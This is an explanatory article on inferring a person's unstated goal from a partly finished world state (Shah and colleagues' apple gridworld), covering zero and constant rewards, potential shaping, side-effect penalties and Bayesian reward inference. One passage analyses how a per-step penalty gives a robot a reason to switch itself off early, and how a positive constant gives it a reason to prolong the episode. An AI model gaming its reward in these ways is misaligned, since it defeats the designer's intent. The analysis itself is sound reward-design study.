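# Inferring an unstated goal from a partly completed world state when the reward says nothing

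## The problem: a half-finished task and a reward that says nothing

Inferring a goal from the state of the world is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, or a program that acts) learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Usually a designer writes down the reward and the agent finds the behaviour that earns the most. In this problem the reward is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot guide the agent's behaviour. But someone was working in the same place before the agent arrived, and the agent has to infer what she was trying to achieve from what she left behind.

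*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which a robot is placed in a gridworld, a simulated floor plan divided into squares, with three apple trees and a basket. A person named Alice has already been there. The basket was empty when she began and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The robot's job is to harvest apples, but nobody has told it this, and its reward is zero in every state.

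### The terms, in the apple world

A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment. Here, it gives the robot's position, how many apples are on the trees and in the basket, and whether the robot is carrying one. An *action* is what the robot does in one time step, and doing nothing usually counts as an action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. The number of steps in the trajectory is the *horizon*, $T$, and the sum of the rewards along it is the *return*. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) is a follow-up that moved the method from gridworlds to simulated robot bodies. It defines the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected return, weighting every step's reward equally,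 while much other work discounts later rewards.

Both papers assume that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of *features*, the measured properties of that state:

$$r(s;\theta)=\theta^{\top} f(s)$$

Here $f(s)$ is the list of feature values and $\theta$ is the list of weights, which specifies what someone wants in this framework. In the apple world, the features are the number of apples in the basket, the number still on the trees, the robot's position, and whether the robot is holding an apple.

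The *specified reward* is the one the robot receives, and in the apple world all its weights are zero. The *true reward* represents what the person wants. The experimenters use it to score the robot afterwards, and the robot never sees it. Shah and colleagues describe the goal as harvesting apples, and the simplest matching reward gives a weight of 1 to apples in the basket and 0 to everything else. Over four steps, the specified return is zero whatever the robot does. If the robot stands still, the basket holds two apples throughout and the true return is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. If it drops in a third apple at the third step, the true return is 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10.

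The weighted sum limits which goals the robot can attribute to Alice. A positive weight on apples in the basket makes three better than two and four better than three. No weight on that count can express "two apples, and then stop". A robot with these features therefore cannot consider that Alice had finished, though a person looking at the basket might.

The robot arrives at time 0 and finds the *observed state*, $s_0$. Alice began $T$ steps before that, in the *earlier state*, $s_{-T}$. In the apple world, the basket is empty in $s_{-T}$ and holds two apples in $s_0$. The robot did not see any of the steps in between, such as Alice walking to a tree or picking an apple.

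That gap separates the problem from ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still describes IRL as watching an agent's actions and inferring the reward it optimises, though it drops the word "optimal" and studies a person who is still learning the task. In both versions the observer has a record of states and actions, whereas Shah and colleagues have only the last state of one trajectory. They call their problem IRL from a single state.

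Working backwards from behaviour to reward requires some assumption about how the one produces the other. If Alice always took the best action, a single slip on her part would rule out her real goal. The usual remedy is to assume that she is *Boltzmann-rational*: she chooses better options more often, and the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the rule in this form for an option $c$ from a set of options:

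$$P(c)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, r(c)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. If two options are worth 3 and 2, she picks the better one half the time at $\beta = 0$, about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$. She is less reliable when the options are closer in value. If they are worth 2.1 and 2, her choice at $\beta = 1$ is close to a coin toss. For someone who acts step by step, the value of an action includes what it leads to later. Walking towards a tree may earn Alice nothing at that moment, but it lets her put another apple in the basket later.

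In support of the Boltzmann rule as a model of human choice, Jeon and colleagues cite its wide use in psychology and economics and give a derivation. If someone settles for options that come, on average, within a fixed margin of the best, the rule is the maximum-entropy description of her choices, meaning the one that assumes least beyond that margin. This supports the rule as a default but leaves open whether Alice's mistakes follow it. Researchers still use it, including for subjects other than people. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a Boltzmann rule, with a value linear in features, to the actions of language models and interprets the fitted value as what a model prefers.

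### Effort as evidence

The method relies on the fact that people have been acting in the world for their own ends, so by the time a robot arrives, the world is already partly as they want it. If something about it would have taken work to bring about, somebody probably wanted it that way. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) applies this reasoning to the apple case. Apples don't get into baskets by themselves, so Alice must have made the effort to pick them and put them there.

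The Boltzmann assumption turns that remark into something a machine can compute. If Alice had no interest in apples, she would act more or less at random, and random steps would rarely lead her to reach a tree, pick an apple, carry it to the basket and drop it in, let alone twice. If she wanted apples in the basket, she would do this readily, so finding two apples there is much more probable under the second hypothesis.

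Leaving something alone can also take effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a room with a spotless floor. If its owners had wanted the floor dirty, they would have dirtied it, and if they had not cared, someone would at some point have walked across it in dirty shoes. The remaining explanation is that they want it clean. The same reasoning applies to an unbroken vase standing where Alice often passes, but not to dust on a vase, which gathers under nearly any set of preferences because nobody has to do anything to cause it. A dusty vase is therefore poor evidence that its owner likes dust.

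In a later article, *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) ask how a visitor who walks into a room with an elaborate house of cards in it knows not to knock it down. They argue that the visitor knows because the structure plainly took someone a lot of work. The knowledge can't come from past experience, since the visitor has presumably never seen such a structure, or from instinct, since no hunter-gatherer came across card houses while foraging. They concede in a footnote that some visitors would knock it down at once for fun, but even those visitors know that they are destroying something. Recognising another person's goal and adopting it are therefore separate steps, and the apple robot needs to do both.

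The card-house argument is persuasive about goals, but the inference takes more than one look at the room. The visitor has never seen this structure but knows a great deal about cards, including that they do not stack themselves. Without that knowledge, the inference would fail. If apples regularly rolled into baskets on their own, two apples in a basket would be no sign that anyone wanted them there. Lindner and colleagues say the observer must distinguish the parts of a state that the person could not control from the parts that she deliberately designed. Shah and colleagues meet this requirement by giving the robot a complete model of how its world works and features chosen by hand, assumptions they call unrealistic.

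Completed work points to a goal, but undone work may only mean that time ran out. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to tidy it. An observer would find it hard to work out from the mess how clean Bob would ideally like the room to be. Any half-finished task includes both completed and undone work. Alice has put two apples in the basket, but she may not have wanted the ones still on the trees, or she may not have got to them.

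### Where the idea came from

The original concern was what robots should leave unchanged. Shah and colleagues trace it to the *frame problem*, which they credit to McCarthy and Hayes. A description of an action has to specify what stays the same as well as what changes, and the list of things that stay the same is very long. Programmers face a version of this problem when they prove software correct, because they have to list every quantity the program does not alter. Reward design has the same weakness, since a designer remembers to reward the task but forgets the many existing conditions that should be preserved.

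Shah and Krasheninnikov illustrate this with a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves and so has a reason to hurry. The reward doesn't penalize it for tracking dirt over the furniture or knocking over a cabinet of wine. Such damage is called a *side effect*, and researchers had already proposed penalizing an agent for changes that wouldn't have happened if it had done nothing. But these penalties also discourage changes that people want. A robot sent for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, because making it would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee machine. To tell good changes from bad ones, the robot needs some knowledge of what people care about, which is why Shah and Krasheninnikov turned to IRL.

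IRL, however, needs people to provide behaviour, and related methods need people's judgments. Lindner and Shah mention that one such method needed 750 human comparisons of video clips to train a simulated cheetah to run forward. Using the state of a room requires no extra work from anyone. The group presented the idea at a 2018 workshop on learning from instruction in *The Implicit Preference Information in an Initial State*, whose abstract is about telling a household robot what not to do. The 2019 paper keeps that emphasis and describes the observed state as particularly useful for inferring which side effects people mind. In the apple world, the reward is zero, so the robot must infer the task itself from the state, not just which side effects to avoid.

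Jeon and colleagues then included the idea in a broader framework that treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices that carry information about reward, such as demonstrating a task, comparing two trajectories, pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. They also include the state of the world, through which people "leak" information unintentionally, for example by lining up shoes at an entrance. The options are all the states in which the person could have left the world, and each option stands for the past trajectories that end there. On this reading, Alice chose a basket with two apples over the other possible states, although she never made that choice deliberately.

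### An observed state is not a target state

In an older use of a single state in reinforcement learning, a designer gives the agent a *goal state* and rewards it for getting there. As in the half-finished task, the agent receives one state and no written instructions, but it can infer quite different things from that state.

*STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the goal-state approach. It trains language-model agents in text-based household and science environments and generates the training tasks automatically. A random explorer moves through the environment, a program keeps some of the observations it reached, and the agent must get from the starting state to one of them. The reward is 1 when the agent's current observation matches the target and 0 otherwise. No human picks the individual targets, but each is still a goal state because the agent knows it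 is the state to reach.

Nobody has attached such a label to the observed state in the apple world. It is the robot's starting state, and Alice left it that way while pursuing her own goals. A robot that mistook it for a target would do nothing, because it would already be there. To get from the two apples to a third, the robot has to treat the state as the product of a goal and infer what goal would have produced it.

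### Zero, constant and rare rewards

An agent can appear equally aimless under a zero reward, a constant reward or a rare reward. With a zero reward, as in the apple world, the robot earns nothing whatever it does. With a constant reward of 5 points per step, it ends a hundred-step episode with 500 points whether it harvests apples or spins on the spot. As long as all episodes have the same length, both rewards are *uninformative*, meaning every available policy has the same expected return.

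A rare reward differs from one that is always zero, because some policies have higher expected returns than others. Suppose the robot earned 1 point when the tenth apple landed in the basket and nothing at any other time. It might collect only zeros for thousands of episodes, just as it would if the reward were always zero. But if it explored long enough, or more cleverly, it could discover that the policies differ. Lei and colleagues' matching reward is of this kind, since it stays at zero until the agent reaches the target.

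Their training procedure also shows that a perfectly informative reward can yield an uninformative sample. The learning algorithm makes several attempts at the same target and compares the successes with the failures. When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all 0 or all 1, there is nothing to compare, so the procedure discards the group and draws another. This works because a later group may contain both successes and failures. Under a zero or constant reward in the apple world, no group would allow a comparison, however many attempts the robot made, and any reason to pick a third apple would have to come from outside the reward.

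## Why a zero reward or a constant penalty cannot choose a behaviour

Over $T$ steps, the expected, or average, return of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t)\Big]$$

If $r(s)=0$ in every state, every term in the sum is zero on every trajectory, so $J(\pi)=0$ for every policy. Since all policies have the same return, each is both optimal and worst. This result doesn't depend on the apples, the layout of the world, the length of the episode or discounting.

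Shah and colleagues therefore describe a robot that follows the specified reward in the apple world as behaving arbitrarily. The robot still has to act, and its actions depend on details of its program that nobody meant as instructions. Suppose the program scores every action and takes the best, choosing the first on its list if there is a tie. If "north" is first, the robot walks north until it meets a wall and then keeps pushing against it. If the program breaks ties at random, the robot wanders.

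Learning doesn't help the robot choose a behaviour when every reward is zero. Many learning programs keep a table of *Q-values*, estimates of the return from taking an action in a state and then acting as well as possible. In the simplest version, after each step the program replaces the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the table starts at zero, it stays at zero however long the robot trains. If every entry starts at 1 instead and the discount factor is 0.9, the value of an action drops to 0.9 once the robot tries it, while the values of untried actions stay at 1, so the robot tries each action in turn. This behaviour comes entirely from the starting values and fades as the estimates shrink towards zero, though someone watching could mistake it for curiosity or even a search for apples.

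### Zero reward as an explanation of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Zero reward is always among them, because every policy is optimal under it. If Alice spends the morning picking apples, zero reward explains that no better than it would explain her walking in circles. For this reason, *Learning from humans*, an introductory article in The Gradient, counts zero among the "silly" solutions to the IRL problem.

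Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that people can do the same thing for different reasons, so an observer using IRL shouldn't expect behaviour to identify a single reward. He also explains that a wrong reward is acceptable for copying a behaviour if it helps with the copying, but not for learning what a person wants. Zero reward is unsuitable for either purpose because it doesn't explain what Alice wants and lets a robot that plans with it do anything.

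Ng and Russell therefore added a criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit. Martin, in a university lecture on IRL, describes their first heuristic as maximising the difference between the best action and the second best. Under zero reward that difference is 0 in every state, so any reward that makes Alice's actions clearly better than the alternatives scores higher than zero reward. The criterion needs a limit on the size of the reward, because multiplying a reward by 100 multiplies the difference by 100.

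A different assumption about how Alice behaves can also rule out zero reward. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) argue that other papers give the false impression that rewards can never be identified when they use the example of a constant reward that fits any optimal behaviour. Their counterexample is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which models a person as maximising her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. Shah and colleagues use a version of this model for Alice. In a world without chance events, it makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so under zero reward all trajectories of a given length are equally likely. If Alice has five actions available at every step, any particular six-step route from the basket to a tree and back has a probability of 1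 in 15,625. An observer who sees her take that route repeatedly has strong evidence against zero reward.

An observer who knows how Alice handles ties can rule out zero reward even if she never makes mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what an observer could learn about a reward from unlimited data of various kinds. One of their cases is an optimal policy that takes every optimal action with some positive probability. Under zero reward every action is optimal, so if Alice followed such a policy she would eventually take every available action in every state. A single action that she never takes would therefore show that her reward isn't zero. Zero reward can explain any behaviour only if Alice may break ties however she likes, which the assumption of optimality alone allows.

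### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose a designer notices that the robot is idle and, hoping to hurry it along, takes away one point per step. More generally, let the designer add a constant $c$ to the reward at every step of an episode that always lasts $T$ steps. Each policy's return becomes

$$J'(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(s_t)+c\big)\Big]=J(\pi)+cT$$

The added amount $cT$ doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't change the difference in score between any two policies. With zero reward and $c=-1$ over ten steps, every policy scores −10 instead of 0, whether the robot harvests or pushes against the wall.

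In an episode that never ends, the designer needs a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 to keep the sum finite. The constant then adds

$$c+\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\dots=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

For $c=-1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ this is again −10 for every policy. Without discounting, every policy's total would diverge to minus infinity, so the totals could not distinguish one policy from another.

A person who sometimes makes mistakes is no more sensitive to the constant than a perfect optimiser. Under the Boltzmann rule, if the value $Q(a)$ of every action rises by the same amount $k$, the probability of an action $a$ is

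$$\frac{e^{\beta(Q(a)+k)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta(Q(a')+k)}}=\frac{e^{\beta k}\,e^{\beta Q(a)}}{e^{\beta k}\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(a')}}=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

Subtracting ten points from both options in the earlier example changes their values from 3 and 2 to −7 and −8, but at $\beta=1$ she still picks the better one about 73% of the time.

The constant also shifts the values of all available actions equally when someone acts over many steps. Shah and colleagues' model of Alice computes values backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, the constant raises the value of every action by $c$. The model summarises the value of a state as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its action values, so that also rises by $c$. One step earlier, each action receives its own $c$ and leads to states whose values have all risen by $c$, so every action's value rises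 by $2c$. The same reasoning applies at each step back to the first, so Alice's choice probabilities stay the same throughout.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change what an optimal agent chooses, but it does change how often a Boltzmann-rational person picks the better option. If the options worth 3 and 2 become worth 6 and 4, she picks the better one about 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to every option's reward doesn't change the behaviour of either kind of agent.

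### Rewards that vary and still leave every policy tied

Constants belong to a larger family of changes called *potential shaping*. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, to every state, and adds to each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ the amount

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ never changes which policies are optimal. In the discounted sum over $T$ steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. In an endless discounted episode with bounded potentials, the first term goes to zero, and the second is the same for every policy because they all start in the same state. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022) notes that a constant reward $c$ per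 step is the special case in which every state has the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$. For example, if $c=-1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the potential is 10 and each step adds $0.9\times10-10=-1$.

Shaping can make a zero reward appear to a designer to favour harvesting, even though harvesting and standing still have the same discounted total. Let the specified reward be zero and the potential be the number of apples in the basket, which starts with two, again with $\gamma=0.9$. A robot that adds a third apple at its first step receives $0.9\times3-2=0.7$ for that step, while a robot that stands still receives $0.9\times2-2=-0.2$. With three apples in the basket, every later step gives the harvesting robot −0.3. The discounted total of those later steps is −2.7, so the robot's overall total is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2. The idle robot receives −0.2 at every step forever, which also totals −2 after discounting.

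A learning robot might still harvest for a while under this reward, because the 0.7 arrives first and the losses come later. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Q-values set from the potential. For a broad class of action-selection rules, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable. So a robot with a zero reward and initial Q-values set from apple counts would show the same early tendency to harvest apples.

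The results of Skalse and colleagues make it possible to say exactly which rewards leave every policy optimal, at least in endless discounted episodes. They characterise the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal actions in a given world. Applied to zero reward, where every action is optimal, their condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S')\big]=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(S')\big]-\Phi(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

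Here $S'$ is the next state, which may depend partly on chance. The average reward for each action must equal what some potential would give, but the rewards for individual outcomes can differ from that. For instance, an action that earns +5 or −5 with equal probability counts as one that earns 0. By another of their theorems, all these rewards also give the same Boltzmann-rational policy, which picks every action with equal probability.

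### Penalties for what the agent cannot change

The condition covers penalties for events outside the robot's control. Suppose the robot loses 3 points whenever it rains, and it rains on one step in five whatever the robot does. Over ten steps, the expected loss is 6 points under every policy. The robot may lose 3 points in one episode and 9 in another, but the difference comes from the weather. A learning program with few episodes could still mistake a policy for a good one because it happened to try that policy on dry days. More episodes would correct the error, leaving all the policies tied again.

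Kim and colleagues give a more extreme case, a world in which the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. One state earns 10 points more than all the others, but every policy visits it equally often, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another. If the agent could influence the next state, the same reward would give it a reason to head for the valuable state. A constant reward in an endless episode, by contrast, favours no policy whatever the world's dynamics. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that, apart from rescaling, potential shaping is the only change to a reward that is guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every world. Any other change may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the world.

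A penalty for something that has already happened has much the same effect as a zero reward, because it lowers every policy's score equally. If Alice bruised an apple before the robot arrived and the robot loses 5 points for it, every policy starts from −5. If the robot instead loses a point at every step while a bruised apple exists, and it can do nothing about the bruise, it loses the same amount per step whatever it does. The tie breaks only if the damage can be undone. For example, a robot with a mop might lose a point for every step on which the floor is wet. Over ten steps, it scores −3 if the floor is dry from the fourth step on and −10 if it leaves the water there. The scores differ because the robot controls how long the floor stays wet, even though the spill has already happened.

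### When the agent can end the episode

The proof for constants applies only when every episode lasts equally long. If the robot can leave early, for instance by switching itself off, a reward of −1 per step favours leaving sooner. Leaving at step 2 gives a total reward of −2, while working until step 10 gives −10. A penalty meant to make the robot work faster therefore gives it a reason to quit. A Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta=1$ choosing between those two plans would be $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ times as likely to quit at step 2, because the total rewards differ by 8.

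Discounting reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. With $\gamma=0.9$, the total discounted penalty is 1.9 for leaving at step 2, about 6.5 for working for ten steps and then stopping, and 10 for never leaving.

If the episode ended when the basket was full, the sign of a constant reward would determine whether the robot tried to fill it. At +1 per step, the robot would do best by prolonging the episode, so it would have a reason to keep the basket from filling up. At −1 per step, it would fill the basket as fast as it could. An observer might then conclude that the designer had rewarded apples, although the reward contains no term for them. Only a reward of zero gives the robot no preference about the episode's length, because the total is zero however long it lasts.

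Potential shaping explains where the earlier proof fails. Gleave defines a *terminal state* as one that the agent never leaves and that gives no further reward, as do Skalse and colleagues. A robot that switches itself off at step 2 therefore receives −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, rather than a constant sequence. Skalse and colleagues also require the potential of a terminal state to be 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, a constant reward of −1 corresponds to a potential of 10 in every other state, so proper shaping would give the final move into the terminal state a reward of $0.9\times0-10=-10$. A robot that left at step 2 would then lose 1 for the first step and, after discounting, 9 for the second, for a total of 10, the same as if it stayed forever. The plain penalty subtracts only 1 for the final move instead of 10, so the robot loses less by leaving.

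Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward design to added rewards that don't come from a potential. A per-step penalty is one of these when the robot can end the episode. This case is easy to overlook because the robot may control the episode's length indirectly. If the episode ends when the battery runs out, and driving drains the battery faster than standing still, a reward of −1 per step favours driving around for no purpose. If the battery lasts ten steps regardless, the total penalty is the same whatever the robot does.

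### Penalties for changing the world

Researchers who wanted agents to avoid side effects proposed penalties that do vary with behaviour, and Shah and colleagues tested two of them in the apple world. The *deviation penalty* measures how far the features of the current state have moved from those of the observed state:

$$R(s)=\theta_{\text{spec}}^{\top}f(s)-\lambda\,\lVert f(s)-f(s_0)\rVert$$

The first term is the specified reward, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Shah and colleagues print a plus sign before the second term, but with a positive $\lambda$ that would reward the robot for making changes, so the sign should be a minus.

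In the apple world the first term is zero. A distance is never negative, so neither the reward at any step nor the return can exceed 0. If nothing else in the world changes the features, a robot that does nothing keeps them at $f(s_0)$ and scores exactly 0. Inaction is therefore optimal for any positive $\lambda$. Shah and colleagues report that the robot does nothing because its reward can never be positive.

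The penalty also applies to the robot's own movement, because the features in the apple world include its position. If the distance is Euclidean, stepping onto the next square changes two position features by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Moving an apple from a tree to the basket also changes two features by 1 each. Standing idle one square away is therefore penalised as much per step as having harvested an apple. The penalty mistakenly makes the starting state a target, as if Alice had finished with it.

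*Relative reachability*, which Shah and colleagues take from work by Krakovna and others in 2018, compares what the agent could still bring about with what it could have brought about by doing nothing. They describe it in words. A change counts as bad if it lowers *coverage*, a measure of how easily the agent can reach other states from the current one, relative to where inaction would have led. They use an undiscounted version, in which the number of steps needed to reach a state doesn't matter. A formula that fits this description is

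$$d(s_t)=\frac1N\sum_{x}\max\big(0,\;C(s'_t,x)-C(s_t,x)\big)$$

where $s'_t$ is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing, $N$ is the number of states, and $C(s,x)$ is 1 if the agent can reach $x$ from $s$ and 0 if it can't.

Shah and colleagues report that this penalty doesn't lead to harvesting either. They give no reason, but one follows from the definition. The penalty is never negative, and it is 0 for a robot that does nothing in a world without chance events, because the two states being compared are the same. When the specified reward is zero, doing nothing is therefore again among the best policies. Whether it is better than harvesting depends on whether the robot can reverse a harvest.

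Consider a simplified world where only the number of apples in the basket matters, the basket holds at most five, and the trees never run out. Suppose first that apples can't come out of the basket again. If the basket has two apples, the robot can still end up with two, three, four or five. Once it adds a third, it can never get back to two. Losing one of the six possible counts brings a penalty of 1/6 at every later step, so doing nothing scores better than harvesting.

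Now suppose that the robot can take apples out of the basket as freely as it puts them in. It can then get from any number of apples in the basket to any other, so the penalty is always 0. All behaviours tie, including harvesting and doing nothing, and whether the robot harvests depends only on how it breaks ties. Shah and colleagues mention no way to take apples out of the basket. If there is none, the irreversible case applies, but the robot can still move around without penalty because it can always walk back.

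A motionless robot may look the same whether all policies tie or inaction scores best, but the two cases differ once the robot acquires a goal from somewhere else. If all policies tie, adding even 0.01 points per step for each apple in the basket makes harvesting the best policy. Under a deviation penalty with $\lambda=0.1$, each extra apple adds about 0.14 per step to the penalty, so the added reward has to exceed that amount before harvesting scores better than inaction, however long the episode.

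### Comparing returns

A designer can look for a tie by computing the total specified reward, including any penalties, for a few policies that are as different as possible. The table shows these totals for a ten-step episode. The robot starts within arm's reach of a tree and the basket holding two apples, and it can switch itself off. Each step's reward depends on the state after the robot's action, and the deviation penalty has a weight of 0.1. The last column shows the totals for a reward that does favour harvesting.

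| Policy | Zero reward | −1 per step | Deviation penalty | 1 per apple in the basket, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | −10 | 0 | 20 |
| Move one square away and stay there | 0 | −10 | −1.4 | 20 |
| Pick an apple, drop it in, then stand still | 0 | −10 | −1.4 | 29 |
| Stand still, then switch off at step 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

The designer should test four policies: doing nothing, doing the intended task, undoing it, and leaving as early as possible. The fourth is needed because −1 per step favours using the off switch to end the episode early, and a designer who tried only the first three would call that reward uninformative. Where outcomes depend on chance, the designer has to average over enough episodes so that chance differences aren't mistaken for a preference.

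If two policies have clearly different expected returns, the reward is informative. Equal returns among a few policies don't show that it is uninformative, because a reward of 1 point for the tenth apple would give all four of these policies a zero. In a world small enough to plan in exactly, the designer can settle the question by using a planner to find the highest possible expected return, then reversing the sign of the reward and planning again to find the lowest. If the two are equal, every policy has the same expected return. The tenth-apple reward is informative by this test whenever the episode is long enough for the robot to harvest ten apples, since the highest return is then 1 and the lowest is 0. In larger worlds, planners only approximate the best policy and may miss a difference. The designer then has to examine the reward term by term and check whether anything the robot does,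 including ending the episode, can change its expected total.

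## From the observed state to an inferred reward

A robot with a zero reward has no reason to put a third apple in the basket unless it can use the two apples already there to infer what Alice wanted. Shah and Krasheninnikov introduce this idea with an algorithm they call completely intractable. For every possible reward function, the robot simulates what Alice would do if she had that reward, and keeps the reward as a candidate if the result is compatible with the observed state.

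A Boltzmann-rational Alice might do almost anything under any reward, so the state she left, $s_0$, strictly rules out few rewards, and the robot has to compare probabilities. It proposes a set of weights $\theta$, predicts how likely Alice would be to take each action under those weights, and adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in $s_0$. The more probable a set of weights makes $s_0$, the better a candidate it is.

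A past is a trajectory $\tau=(s_{-T},a_{-T},\dots,s_{-1},a_{-1},s_0)$. Its probability is

$$p(\tau\mid\theta)=p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\;\mathcal T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is Alice's policy at time $t$, and $\mathcal T$ gives the probability of each next state. Only the policy depends on $\theta$. The robot didn't see which past occurred, so Shah and colleagues sum over all of them:

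$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

This number is the *likelihood* of $\theta$. Bayes' rule combines it with a *prior*, $p(\theta)$, which describes how plausible the weights were before the robot looked at the basket. The result is the *posterior*:

$$p(\theta\mid s_0)\propto p(s_0\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

The procedure ranks rewards without ever proving one correct, since many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

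### Two apples in three steps

The following example is small enough to work out the ranking by hand. Alice starts with an empty basket and, at each of three steps, either adds an apple or rests. Every state that follows gives a reward of $\theta$ for each apple in the basket, so she wants apples there if $\theta$ is positive and prefers to keep them out if it is negative.

An apple that Alice adds at the first step is in the basket in all three states that follow, so adding it is worth $3\theta$ more than resting. The difference is $2\theta$ at the second step and $\theta$ at the third. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$, she chooses an option worth $x$ more than the only alternative with probability $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the logistic function. She therefore adds an apple with probability $\sigma(3\theta)$ at the first step, $\sigma(2\theta)$ at the second and $\sigma(\theta)$ at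 the third. These probabilities don't depend on how many apples she has already added, because each apple is worth the same.

Three pasts leave two apples in the basket. Alice must have rested exactly once, at the last step, the middle one or the first:

$$p(2\mid\theta)=\sigma(3\theta)\,\sigma(2\theta)\,[1-\sigma(\theta)]+\sigma(3\theta)\,[1-\sigma(2\theta)]\,\sigma(\theta)+[1-\sigma(3\theta)]\,\sigma(2\theta)\,\sigma(\theta)$$

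| $\theta$ | Adds at step 1 | Adds at step 2 | Adds at step 3 | Probability of two apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

The likelihood peaks at about 0.45, when $\theta$ is near 0.4, and then falls because an Alice who wanted apples more than that would probably have added one at every step. At $\theta=1$ the probability of finding three apples is 0.61, so finding only two is evidence against such a strong preference.

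Suppose the robot considers only the values −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and thinks them equally probable beforehand. Dividing each likelihood by their sum gives posterior probabilities of about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.45. Two apples make a dislike of apples unlikely but barely separate liking them from not caring, so the robot should not rely much on this evidence.

The inferred weight also combines how strongly Alice holds her preferences, $\theta$, with how reliably she acts on them, $\beta$. Her choices depend on the product of the two, so a person with mild preferences who rarely slips can behave exactly like one with strong preferences who slips often. Shah and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of their formulas, which amounts to fixing it at 1, so a large weight in their results can mean either that Alice cared a lot or that she was careful.

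### Why effort is evidence

In the three-step world, the best value of $\theta$ makes two apples only 1.2 times as probable as indifference does, because an indifferent Alice often ends up with two anyway. A real harvest is harder to complete by accident. Suppose Alice has five actions at every step, and getting an apple into the basket takes four particular actions in a row. If she acts at random, she makes those four moves with probability $(1/5)^4=0.0016$. If she wants apples enough to choose the right action nine times in ten, the probability is $0.9^4\approx0.66$, about 410 times as high. A robot that started with even odds on whether she wanted apples or was acting at random would be more than 99% sure that she wanted them after seeing one in the basket.

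The reward in this model depends on the state and not on the action, so Alice incurs no penalty for carrying an apple rather than standing still. Effort enters the calculation only because random behaviour seldom produces certain outcomes. An unbroken vase in a busy passage can therefore count as the result of effort, even though keeping it intact may not have been tiring.

The dusty vase is the opposite case. If it gathers dust with probability 0.95 whatever Alice wants, every $\theta$ has the same likelihood, and the posterior equals the prior. In practice Alice could have wiped the vase, so the likelihoods differ. Suppose the vase ends up dusty with probability 0.99 if she likes dust, 0.95 if she doesn't care and 0.2 if she wants it clean. Starting from equal priors, the posteriors are about 0.46, 0.44 and 0.09. The dust is evidence against a strong wish for a clean vase, but it doesn't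 show whether Alice likes dust or ignores it.

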